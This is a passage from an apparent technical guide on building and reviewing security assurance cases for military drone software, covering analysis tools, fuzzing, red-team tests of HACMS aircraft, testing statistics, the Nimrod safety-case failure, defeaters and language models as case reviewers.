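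The 2010 paper illustrates the method only with an "oversimplified" example which, as Blanchette and Crosson point out, is not an actual analysis from the programme. In the example, one piece of evidence is red, one yellow and one green. One subclaim is red and none is better than yellow, yet the main claim is yellow. Combining ratings this way may give managers a useful summary, but it would be dangerous for the gateway. If an attacker can get round the gateway, the top-level claim fails however well the signature check works.

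Researchers have not filled the gap. *Security Assurance Cases* (2020), a review of 51 studies, found that 36 had tried to validate their results, but 21 of these used only illustrative examples. Nine drew on commercial products or systems, and experts wrote the cases in only two. Size is another obstacle to publication. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that a case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to 400 documents.

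Safety arguments are somewhat easier to find publicly. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) uses a public collection of 39 human-written arguments for drones. Each covers a single requirement, and they average about 28 elements, so they are far from a complete case for an aircraft.

The BadgeApp case has become a model for others. A badge criterion reproduced by ONAP, an open-source networking project, calls for an assurance case and gives the BadgeApp's as a useful example. More public cases may follow, but mostly for open-source software, whose developers already publish their code. A weapon supplier that starts from the same example will still have to write the arguments about memory errors, captured hardware and operation under attack.

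## Choosing and weighing the evidence

Each claim at the bottom of an assurance case needs evidence that could have shown it to be false. For example, two claims about the drone's gateway are that no file can make its program write outside the memory reserved for it, and that it installs exactly the file it checked. Analysis tools can look for violations of the first claim because that mistake looks much the same in every program. They would probably miss a violation of the second, such as reading the file once to check it and again to install it, because reading a file twice is not an error in most programs. Checking the second claim takes a person who understands what the gateway is for, or a proof about its design.

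### Static analysis

Static analysis tools search code for signs of known types of flaw. They don't need finished hardware, so developers can use them from the start and after every change. A warning that a reviewer has confirmed is good evidence of a weakness. The value of a report with no warnings depends on the tool's recall, the share of real flaws it reports.

NIST measured recall in an exercise that ran from 2018 to 2023. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023) documents 75 bugs in an old version of Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic. Of these, 49 occurred naturally and the researchers planted the other 26. Eleven tools analysed the code, and three found none of the bugs. The other eight found 16 per cent on average, and the best found 23 per cent. Nine of the planted bugs were almost impossible to detect without running the program, but leaving them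 out would raise the average only to about 18 per cent.

The tools found 29 per cent of the planted bugs on average but only 9 per cent of the natural ones, partly because many of the planted bugs were simple. One tool found 11 of the 16 simplest bugs, while all the tools together found one of the 12 hardest. A vendor's score on planted flaws is therefore likely to overstate how well its product finds natural ones.

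More recent figures for natural flaws are similar. *Recall Without Discrimination* (Rajan, 2026) cites a 2025 study of real vulnerabilities in Python programs. The widely used tool CodeQL detected 10.8 per cent of them, Bandit 5.3 per cent and PySA none. Few weapons run on Python, but the tools did no better on the Wireshark code, which was in C, a common language for embedded software.

An older study shows how a test set can mislead. In 2010 the National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software ran nine tools on 59,125 small artificial programs. Its *CAS Static Analysis Tool Study Overview* reports that the average tool covered 8 of 13 classes of weakness and found 22 per cent of the flaws in those classes. But the programs contained only one or two correct pieces of code for each flawed one, so a useless tool that flagged everything would have found every flaw, and about half its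 warnings would have been right.

So both agencies also checked whether a tool could distinguish flawed code from a correct version. In NIST's exercise, one tool found 13 of the Wireshark bugs but gave the same warning for six of them after the researchers fixed the code.

The Department of Defense's sample contract calls for two tools, and the choice of pair matters. In NIST's exercise, the best tool found 17 of the 75 bugs and another found 13. Six of these were the same, so together they found 24. Two other tools found 12 each, but ten were the same, so together they found only 14. A programme should look for tools that find different flaws, and try them on its own code before buying. If two tools that work in different ways report the same flaw, it is more likely to be real. Even the better pair missed two-thirds of the bugs, so two clean reports are weak evidence that code is free of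 flaws.

A sound analyser offers a stronger guarantee because it covers every possible run of a program and must report every place where certain types of flaw could occur, even if this causes false alarms. One such tool, Astrée, reported all 18,954 flawed places in a set of artificial test programs, according to its maker's press release on PresseBox. The result applies only to certain types of flaw, such as memory overflows and division by zero, and real programs are harder to analyse. But a clean report supports the claim that those flaws are absent, if the analyser's assumptions about the compiler and hardware hold. A sound analyser is therefore a good choice for the gateway's claim about memory.

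### AI vulnerability finders

AI systems can demonstrate a flaw as well as warn of it. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched open-source software for about 143 hours without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 48 scored tasks contained 63 vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers had written. The systems earned points for repairs and for inputs that made a program crash or misbehave. Such an input is much better evidence than a warning because anyone can run it again.

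For most teams, more than 80 per cent of these inputs were valid and more than 75 per cent of the repairs were correct. Two teams got less than a third of their repairs right. The winner scored nearly 80 per cent more than the runner-up, mainly because its system kept running while others broke down, so the ranking is a poor guide to which method finds the most flaws.

After the competition, the teams released their systems as open source, but the systems depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) adapted the winning system to run elsewhere and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight open-source projects. OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously tests open-source projects, already covered all eight, so years of automated testing had not found these bugs.

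Newer models still differ greatly in what they find. In November 2026 the vendor Echo tested three of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai, on the same code from three open-source projects. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that they produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models and 100 by only one. If each model had found most of the flaws, their lists would largely have matched. The small overlap suggests that many flaws remain undiscovered, although some of the 100 may turn out to be false alarms.

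Somebody has to check all these findings. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. A supplier that submits only the raw output leaves this work to the buyer.

A note that an AI system has fixed a flaw is also incomplete evidence. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* describes conflicting measurements from 2026. The software company 1Password found that AI systems fully fixed complex vulnerabilities without side effects only 26 per cent of the time. A later review criticised the study's instructions to the AI and found that 86 per cent of the patches blocked the attack supplied with the test. The two figures measure different things, since a patch can block one attack and leave the flaw open to another. The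 evidence for a repair should include new attempts to exploit the flaw and tests that the program still works.

### Dependency scanning, fuzzing and attack by people

A dependency scanner compares a product's components with public catalogues of known vulnerabilities. A clean report supports only the claim that no listed component had a catalogued vulnerability on the date of the scan. It does not cover the supplier's own code or flaws that nobody has reported. The scanner can also miss a library that a developer copied into the product under another name, so the result depends on a complete inventory of components. It may also flag a flaw in code that the product never runs.

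A fuzzing tool sends malformed inputs to a program and saves any input that crashes it, so a crash is excellent evidence that a flaw exists. Fuzzing without a crash supports the claim that the program handles bad input safely, but only for the parts the inputs reached. Testers need a harness, a small piece of code that feeds inputs to one part of the program. Five projects in the AI Cyber Challenge had no harness, and the organisers excluded them from scoring.

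Some flaws are hard for a fuzzer to reach, even with a harness. To find inputs that would trigger the known bugs in Wireshark, NIST's researchers had to guide the fuzzer towards each bug step by step, and this did not always work. A fuzzing report should therefore state how much of the code the inputs executed, as well as how long the tool ran. Fuzzing would also miss the flaw where the gateway reads a file twice, because the gateway would install the malicious software without crashing.

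Penetration testers can combine small weaknesses, guess passwords and exploit a careless installation, all of which a tool that examines only code would miss. A successful break-in refutes the claim that the system is secure, but a failed attempt supports only the claim that a team with that skill, access and time could not get in. For example, a failed attempt by testers who had a week and no source code provides little evidence that the system would resist an intelligence service with years and a stolen copy. A report that omits the testers' skill, access and time is therefore of little use to a reviewer.

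In operational testing, the intended users operate the system under realistic conditions. This can reveal that a crew ignores the alarm when the navigation unit detects false signals, in which case the alarm would not protect them even if the software worked correctly. Operational testing is also the best source of data on how often the system fails in ordinary use.

### Code review and process records

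Code reviewers can compare a program with its purpose, so they have the best chance of noticing that the gateway reads a file twice. But they get tired, and reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same problems. A signed form shows only that a review took place. Better evidence would list the version and files that the reviewers read, the questions they asked and the problems they found. For the gateway, one question should be whether anything can change a file between the check and the installation.

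Process records show how people built the software. NDIA's list of possible evidence includes developers' training records, security clearances and access controls on the development network. Such records can support a claim about how the supplier works, for example that only four named engineers could change the gateway's code. They are indirect evidence about the product, since even trained engineers make mistakes. NDIA adds that the supplier's own processes may help against a malicious employee or subcontractor, but are typically ineffective if the whole organisation is malicious.

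Suppliers also need evidence about their tools. A compiler turns source code into a form that can run. NDIA cites Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that a corrupted compiler could plant a back door in everything it produced, and that reviewers of the source code would see nothing wrong. NDIA therefore wants suppliers to qualify any tool that replaces a step in the process if nobody verifies its output.

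### What failure-free testing can show

Operational tests can support a numerical claim if enough of them pass. Suppose the drone's navigation unit has a probability p of failing on any one flight. The chance that it completes n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p if a unit as bad as p would pass the test no more than 5 per cent of the time:

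(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Claimed limit on failures per flight | Flights needed without a failure | Time at ten flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 30 days |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 10 months |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 8 years |

For a small claimed failure probability p, testers need about 3/p flights without a failure, so a claim ten times as strong needs ten times as many flights. If the unit fails once, they need about 4,700 flights in total to support the 0.001 claim. If engineers then fix the fault, a cautious reviewer would restart the count because the program has changed.

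In 1993 two pairs of researchers used this kind of reasoning to set limits on what testing can show. Butler and Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered very low failure rates, such as one failure in a billion hours. Under the version of the formula for continuous operation, testers would need about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure to demonstrate that rate. A thousand copies running in parallel would still take 340 years.

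Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of the program and multiplying the versions' failure probabilities. Multiplying them is valid only if the versions fail independently. Programmers may make the same mistakes, and an experiment to rule this out at such low failure rates would again take too long.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a long run without failures says about the future. If observers start with no particular opinion about the failure rate and see t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is:

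t / (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has about a 99 per cent chance of completing a ten-hour mission, but only a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failure. A much stronger prediction requires either far more testing or good reasons from another source to expect a low failure rate.

These calculations depend on assumptions that the evidence must justify. The test flights must be representative, with the same mix of weather, routes and signals as real missions. They must also be independent. If the unit slowly runs out of memory over several days, short flights with a restart before each one will never expose the fault, however many are flown. The testers must also notice every failure, which is difficult if a wrong position looks plausible.

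An adversary breaks the first two assumptions. Suppose one particular 64-bit number in a message shuts down the navigation unit. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ such numbers, so this one will almost certainly not appear by chance in 29,956 test flights. The testers can correctly claim a failure probability below 0.0001 for ordinary flights. But p depends on the inputs as well as the program, and an enemy who sends the number on every flight has changed the inputs. More test flights of the same kind would not help. The failures are also no longer independent, since the same message can shut down the unit on every aircraft in the fleet at once.

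### Formal proof and DARPA's HACMS programme

A formal proof can cover every input, including any an enemy would choose. Engineers write down mathematically what the software must do, and a computer checks a proof that the code does it. The result is only as reliable as the specification and the assumptions behind the proof.

DARPA tested the approach on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes work on a hobbyist quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots. A "red team" of professional attackers first examined the original vehicles, with six weeks' access to the source code and documents. They took control of the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer,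 Gacek and colleagues) reports that they broke into the helicopter within an hour.

The defenders then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They proved three properties of the whole system:

- The software is memory safe, so attacks that depend on overwriting memory do not work.
- The quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or does not come from an authenticated sender.
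- The motor controller eventually acts on every authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the quadcopter.

The red team spent another six weeks on the new version, again with the source code, but could attack only by radio. They failed to break in. In the second phase, the defenders added unverified camera software and isolated it with seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) that researchers had already proved correct. This time the red team started inside the camera software's partition, with full administrator rights. They destroyed the camera software during a flight, but they could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight controls.

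The last phase included an attack much like one through the drone's maintenance display. Testers plugged a compromised maintenance device into the helicopter to try to spread a virus from the data logger to other software. In another test, they used malicious camera software to try to change the helicopter's route. Both attacks failed. DARPA (2025) reports that the programme also ran an attack with two test pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

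This is unusually good evidence, because the red team attacked the same vehicles before and after the changes and knew how they worked. The team's failed attacks support the proofs, which explain why those attacks failed. Still, the team had only a few six-week periods, which is short by an intelligence service's standards. In its final report, the team wrote that the vehicles resisted "most forms of attack", which is a weaker claim than saying nobody can hack them.

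Several things lay outside the proofs:

- Physical attacks on the quadcopter, and faults in the hardware, which the researchers assumed to be correct.
- Radio jamming, which can stop a message from arriving.
- Stolen credentials. The vehicles obey any command from an authorised user, including one to crash.
- The operating system on the helicopter's flight computer, and most of the tool that assembled the final software.

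*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) adds that HACMS did not consider commands that seem harmless but can make an aircraft fail. None of the three properties concerns false satellite signals either. A supplier could prove all three for the drone's navigation unit and still have no evidence for the claim that an outsider cannot shift its reported position by more than 200 metres.

Assumptions can also fail in the part of a system that engineers think they have covered. CompCert is a compiler with a proof that its output matches the source code. In 2011, researchers tested it and other compilers with randomly generated programs and found bugs in an unverified part of CompCert and in the model of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, they had found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code, although they found such errors in every other compiler they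 tested. Fisher and colleagues therefore recommend testing before attempting a proof. Testing afterwards is a good way to check the proof's assumptions.

Proof takes a lot of work, which is another reason to reserve it for critical components. The seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 lines of code and took two person-years to design and write. Proving it correct took another eleven person-years and about 480,000 lines of proof. Later projects can reuse this work. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran unmodified multi-drone mission software on seL4 in a simulation that included real hardware. The microkernel isolates that software from other programs, but the proof does not establish that the software itself is correct.

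### Tests for adequate evidence

NDIA's 2008 guidebook lists conditions that any item of evidence must meet. Suppose, for example, the gateway's supplier submits a report that the gateway rejected all 50,000 forged files in a test.

- **Provenance and quality.** The evidence must come from a source good enough for the claim it supports. A reviewer should ask who made the forgeries, whether the testers work for the supplier, and whether they used the real gateway or a simulation.
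- **Context and criteria.** The evidence must fit the conditions stated in the argument. The case assumes that an attacker controls the maintenance display, so a test with an honest display that sends each file only once does not qualify.
- **Coverage.** If inputs or conditions can vary, the evidence must cover all the possibilities or a sample large enough to justify the argument. Fifty thousand copies of one trick are a poor sample. The report should break the forgeries down by method and include files of different sizes, interrupted transfers and a gateway that has just restarted.
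- **Unique identification.** The argument must point to one particular item. "Signature test report" is ambiguous if the supplier tested three versions of the gateway, so the reference should give the report's number and the exact software version.
- **Verifiability and auditability.** Somebody else must be able to check the result. The supplier should keep the forged files, the test program, its settings and the raw logs, so that an assessor can repeat part of the test.
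- **Protection.** The supplier should keep the evidence under configuration management, which records every change and controls who may make one. Otherwise an employee could replace a failed result with a later success, and the reviewer would never learn about the failure.

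## Reviewing an assurance case for faults

On 2 September 2006 a fire broke out on a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, over Afghanistan. The aircraft exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. The officials responsible for the Nimrod's safety case had rated the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft as "tolerable".

The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, to find out how this had happened. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is useful to reviewers of assurance cases because it established who had written, read and signed the case.

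### How the Nimrod's safety case missed a fire

Fuel most probably overflowed while RAF Nimrod XV230 was refuelling in the air, then ignited on a hot-air duct. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a repost of Haddon-Cave's executive summary, traces the danger to three design decisions. Engineers installed the duct in about 1969, added to the hot-air system in about 1979 and fitted permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

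The safety case, produced between 2001 and 2005, was the best opportunity to find these flaws. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot-air duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the company's reports carefully. QinetiQ had not read them at all. The project team and QinetiQ both signed off the work. The project team later assessed the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable".

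Haddon-Cave (2017) reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write the aircraft's safety case, and few there knew it existed. He concluded in his review that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. Nobody can prove this, but it is plausible because the hazard was already listed and a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004. He also blamed years of reorganisation and a 20 per cent cost-cutting target, which had distracted the ministry from airworthiness.

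Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to become short "risk cases", which the armed forces would write themselves with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also proposed defining them as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed" to a level as low as reasonably practicable. The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, as he recalled in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), but the new name and definition did not last. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, still calls the document a safety case in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* and defines it as a structured argument supported by evidence. Keeping the word "argument" was sensible because the Authority had found that too many safety cases were just stores of evidence, with nothing to connect the evidence to the claim.

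The recommendation to write cases in-house is hard to apply to software, because the supplier knows the code best and may be the only one who has it. A buyer can let the supplier write the case but still needs its own engineers who can understand and challenge it, in keeping with Haddon-Cave's advice that organisations should not outsource their thinking when they outsource work.

### Common faults and their visible signs

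Other safety cases have had faults like those in the Nimrod case. Haddon-Cave listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general, many of which had already come up at the public inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. He also recommended an article on seven traps in writing safety cases by Tim Kelly, who developed the six-step method for building arguments. In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues published a taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments, based partly on a survey of real arguments. Reviewers can look for signs of most of these faults.

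Many people who worked on the Nimrod case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because engineers had modified the aircraft during those years and the air force was using it more heavily by the end. An author who assumes the system is safe tends to judge every hazard acceptable and see no need for changes. The software equivalent is "ten years in service without a breach", which may only mean that nobody attacked the system or that nobody noticed an attack. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid advise authors to argue that the risks are controlled, and to say where they are not, rather than argue that the system is safe.

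Evidence may also have little to do with the claim above it. Kelly's example is a claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", supported by a reference to the hazard log. A reference to a whole document rather than a particular result is a warning sign, and the reviewer should read the document. Anyone who had checked the entries in the Nimrod hazard log would have seen how many were open. The reviewer can also check version numbers and dates. Cases for old aircraft often described the aircraft as designed and ignored decades of wear. A software supplier makes the same mistake if it tests version 1 of the drone's gateway and delivers version 2.

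Missing hazards are harder to spot because the reviewer has no text to criticise. Hazards may be missing if the case doesn't explain how the hazard list was compiled, or if the listed contributors include no users or maintainers. The reviewer can check whether the case covers each of the last twenty incident reports or serious bugs from the system and related systems. The reviewer should also look for missing safeguards. The Nimrod case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where fuel and hot pipes were close together. Talking to the drone's technicians might reveal that they leave the maintenance display plugged in overnight, which the designers never expected.

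Hidden assumptions, which the case's author may not notice, often show up in phrases such as "in normal use", "trained staff will" or "not credible". *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) points out that case authors sometimes assume that reviewers know as much about the system as its developers do. Other assumptions are about the process and appear nowhere in the case. Haddon-Cave found that people had trusted the Nimrod's safety arrangements because they were complex, and had relaxed because the original manufacturer was doing the work.

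If the supplier writes the case after fixing the design, it has a strong reason to defend that design. Kelly calls the result an "apologetic" safety case. In such a case, the supplier typically admits that a feature does not quite work as intended, then explains why this does not matter. A reviewer can ask the supplier to name one design change that resulted from writing the case. If there is none, the case probably came too late to influence the design. For old systems a late case is unavoidable, but McDermid and Kelly advise against reconstructing the case that somebody should have written decades earlier. They suggest starting with how people use the system today and looking for hazards whose controls are inadequate.

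Excessive length can hide all of these faults. Haddon-Cave heard that consultants padded safety cases to justify their invoices, and he has seen GSN diagrams that were yards long. A reviewer should be suspicious if a trivial hazard gets as much space as a catastrophic one. It can help to ask the author for a single page that lists the worst ways the system could fail and where the case deals with each. Some systems do need hundreds of pages, and an author who shortens a case to make it "succinct" may cut the awkward parts. Lord Cullen, who led the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, suggested that a safety case should describe the methods used and refer readers elsewhere for the details.

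### Defeaters and eliminative argumentation

A reviewer who doubts part of an assurance case needs to state the doubt precisely enough for the supplier to answer it. Engineers often phrase such a doubt, called a defeater, as an "unless" clause. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a small drone that "can safely fly in current wind conditions", unless there is unexpected turbulence higher up. They found that many defeaters in the literature amounted to "unless it doesn't work", which is too vague to use.

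John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of the Software Engineering Institute developed eliminative argumentation, in which a team lists reasons to doubt a claim and tries to eliminate them. There are three kinds of defeater:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason why the claim itself may be false.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the claim might be false even if everything that supports it is true.

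Take again the claim that unauthorised users cannot gain control of a system through the network. Its three subclaims are that every command passes one login check, that the check works, and that there is no other route, which the supplier supports with a scan. A reviewer might raise these doubts:

| Doubt | Kind | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Unless the remote maintenance service accepts commands without a login | Rebutting: it attacks the subclaim "no other route" | Send the service a harmless command and see whether the system obeys |
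| Unless the supplier scanned a laboratory copy with different settings | Undermining: it attacks the scan | Repeat the scan on the installed system |
| Unless an attacker has stolen a user's password | Undercutting: it attacks the step from the subclaims to the claim | Require something more than a password, or narrow the claim |

The kinds of fault are worth separating because they have different consequences. If the maintenance service does obey the command, the subclaim is false, and the supplier has to change the system because more evidence won't help. If the scan used the wrong settings, the subclaim may still be true, but nobody has shown it. The stolen password is a problem even if all three subclaims are true, because the login check would be working correctly when it let the thief in.

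Suppose the supplier turns off the maintenance service, repeats the scan and finds no other route. To deal with stolen passwords, it also requires users to plug in a security key when they log in. The reviewer then applies the same method to these answers. The new scan might have missed a connection that opens only during start-up, so the testers scan again while the system restarts. A user might leave the security key in an unattended computer, where a thief who also has the password could use it. The supplier could add a rule that users must remove their keys, but some will forget. The programme may then decide the remaining risk is small enough to accept, and record it with the name of the person who accepted it.

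This is close to the practice of turning each doubt into a side-claim and finding evidence for it. The main difference is psychological. People trying to support a claim tend to notice evidence in its favour, as the Nimrod's engineers did, while people trying to break it get credit for finding problems.

The method can eliminate only the doubts that somebody has thought of. If nobody on the team had mentioned the maintenance service, the team could have eliminated every doubt on its list and still left the system open to attack. Goodenough and colleagues proposed the proportion of eliminated doubts as a measure of confidence, but that proportion depends on how hard the team looked for doubts.

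### Keeping a record of doubts

A doubt may come back years after the review, when the system changes or the people who settled it have left. To preserve the reasoning, Gohar and colleagues designed a standard form, the Defeater Card. They drew up 16 requirements for it after surveying 46 papers. Besides an identifier, a version and a status, the card has six sections:

- What: the claim or evidence in doubt, a description of the doubt, and how somebody found it.
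- Why: the reasons for taking it seriously, the assumptions behind it and how serious it could be.
- Who: the expertise of the people who raised it, and any automated tools they used.
- When: what triggers the problem, how often, and at which stage of the system's life.
- Where: the component and the operating conditions.
- How: the remedy, the evidence that it works, its limitations and the remaining risk.

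One example concerns a drone that flies beyond its operator's sight and combines radar, a camera and radio signals from other aircraft to avoid collisions. The safety argument depends on the assumption that several sensors are more reliable than one. But the sensors sometimes disagree, for instance in glare, and the drone then switches back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The proposed remedy is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. The card also records that this remedy is not available on every drone and that the drone may still miss an approaching aircraft.

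A form can make gaps easier to see, but someone can fill in every box without resolving the doubt, so the completed card still needs a critical reader. In one section the problem occurs on two of eight test flights, and in another on 15 per cent of 100 missions, with no explanation of how the figures are related. The card treats a delay of more than 1.5 seconds as a violation of a two-second limit, which does not follow. It also mentions radar clutter as a cause, which limiting where the camera points would not address.

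Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many minor doubts and resolves them while leaving out the serious ones. They have published a dozen more cards, covering seven systems, but have not yet tested whether cards improve reviews in practice. A full card for every small query would also add to the paperwork that Haddon-Cave complained about. A programme could use full cards for doubts about its most critical claims and a line in a spreadsheet for each of the others.

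### A procedure for the review

The programme should first choose reviewers who did not write the case and do not gain from its approval. At least one should know how people use the system in practice, and at least one should be good at criticising arguments, a skill Kelly found too often missing. Reviewers need a clear role as well as formal independence. QinetiQ, for example, was independent of BAE Systems but never clarified its role. The reviewers' terms should therefore state which documents they must read, whom they report to and whether they can withhold approval.

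Before opening the case, reviewers should read a description of the system and its incident reports, talk to some users, and write their own list of ways the top-level claim could fail. Once they have read the supplier's list, they will find it harder to think of anything else.

They can then follow the four stages in the GSN standard, which Yu and colleagues summarise:

1. Understand the argument. Find the claims, the context and the evidence, and trace how they connect.
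2. Check the structure. Look for circular arguments, claims with nothing beneath them and evidence with no clear purpose.
3. Check that the wording is complete and unambiguous.
4. Challenge the argument. Decide whether the support is strong enough, and raise a defeater where it is not.

Each stage is harder than the one before, and the fourth needs the most knowledge of the system. If a case is long or confusing, reviewers may use up their time working out what the argument is, then comment mainly on its presentation. A programme can avoid this by returning any case that fails the first three stages for the supplier to correct, so that reviewers keep most of their time for the fourth.

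In that last stage, the reviewers ask different questions about different parts of the argument:

- For a claim: what observation would show that it is false?
- For an assumption: who checks that it is still true, and what happens if it is not?
- For a step in the argument: if every subclaim is true, how could the claim still be false?
- For several items of evidence under one claim: could the same mistake have affected all of them?
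- For a single item of evidence: which version does it cover, who produced it, and what result would have counted as a failure?

Haddon-Cave would add the question "Can you show me?" A former railway inspector told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that auditors tended to follow the paperwork without checking what was happening in practice. To test the drone's gateway, the reviewers could plug a laptop into the maintenance port and try to load an unsigned file. They should examine every branch under a Level I function this way and sample the other branches.

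Each doubt needs a definite outcome. The supplier can change the design, provide better evidence or narrow the claim, or the authorising official can accept the risk in writing. If the reviewers decide that a doubt was mistaken, they should record why, because a later reviewer may raise the same doubt. The supplier should not be able to close a doubt until the person who raised it, or another independent reviewer, agrees that the answer is good enough.

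The review report should state on its first page how many doubts remain open and how serious they are. The reviewers should take this information from the records, since a supplier's presentation may leave it out. The report should also say what each signature means. One person may sign to confirm that the case is accurate as far as they know, another that it follows the rules, and a third that they accept the remaining risk. Requiring each signatory to list the documents they have read makes it harder to sign a case without reading it.

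### Language models as reviewers and authors

Reviewing a long case takes skilled reviewers so much time that researchers have tried to automate part of it. In November 2025 Yu and colleagues reported an experiment with four large language models: GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google, and DeepSeek-R1. The experiment used five published cases written by people, three about automated driving functions, one about a drug infusion pump and one about an instant messaging server. One case served as a worked example, and the models reviewed the other four.

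Each model applied the four stages of the GSN standard to every case, with three styles of instruction and five repetitions, which produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers scored the reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). With brief instructions, the models' average scores for how well they explained their findings ranged from 2.65 to 3.65. When the researchers told the models to identify each issue, describe it and suggest a remedy, these averages improved to between 1.1 and 2.05. DeepSeek-R1 was the best overall, followed by GPT-4.1.

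Some of the findings were useful. DeepSeek-R1 identified that the infusion pump's case included a claim that overdoses had been dealt with, but no argument or evidence for it. But all the models sometimes made things up, such as parts of a case that did not exist. They also failed to list every duplicated label when asked, a job that a short conventional program can do without error.

The models rated the cases themselves as mediocre, with averages between 2.5 and 3.75 out of five. Although these averages were similar, the models disagreed a lot, scoring between −0.16 and 0.15 on a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. A programme would have learned very little from asking one of these models to rate a case.

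The experiment could not measure what share of the faults the models found, because nobody had a complete list of the faults in these cases. A review can be clear and informative and still miss the most important gap. The cases were also small, with 24 to 76 elements. Much more capable models have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. A programme that wants to rely on a model still needs to know how many faults it misses.

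A programme can measure for itself how well a model finds faults by planting some in a copy of a sound case. For the drone's gateway, it could delete the side-claim that the gateway installs only the exact file it checked, replace a test report with one for an older version, and remove a hazard from the list. It would then run the model several times, because its answers vary, and count the planted faults it finds and the false alarms it raises. The faults should differ in difficulty, because a model that detects a missing report may still miss a missing side-claim.

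According to Yu and colleagues, most research on language models and assurance cases has concerned writing cases and suggesting defeaters. Suggesting defeaters is probably the safer use. If a model proposes twenty doubts and fifteen are useless, an engineer loses an hour or so but may gain a doubt that nobody had considered. A plausible but false argument in a case written by a model may survive until an attacker finds it. In a 2025 memorandum for NASA, Graydon and Lehman critically examined the proposals for using language models in this work and concluded that further research was needed to establish whether the models can do it.

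Model-written cases also repeat some of the problems of the Nimrod safety case. A supplier can now generate hundreds of fluent pages with almost no effort, including pages about hazards that its engineers have never discussed. Haddon-Cave regards a safety case as an aid to thinking, and engineers who only approve a finished draft may do little of that thinking. A model could reasonably fill in a reusable pattern or draft descriptions of test results, but the engineers should themselves write the steps that connect evidence to claims, and be able to defend those steps to a reviewer without the model's help.

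If the same model writes and reviews a case, it may overlook the same gap twice. Using a different model for the review helps only if the two make different mistakes. The programme can check whether they do by planting faults. A model's review should add to the independent human review, not replace it, and a person should decide whether to close each doubt.

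## Deciding how much confidence a case deserves

After the review, the authorising official has to accept or reject an argument that is never certain. If the official rejects it, the drone tracks no ships. The official needs to know how likely the argument is to be wrong, and how bad the consequences would be if it were.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine the two in one formula. If P is the official's confidence in the argument, the overall risk R is:

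R = P × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is not)

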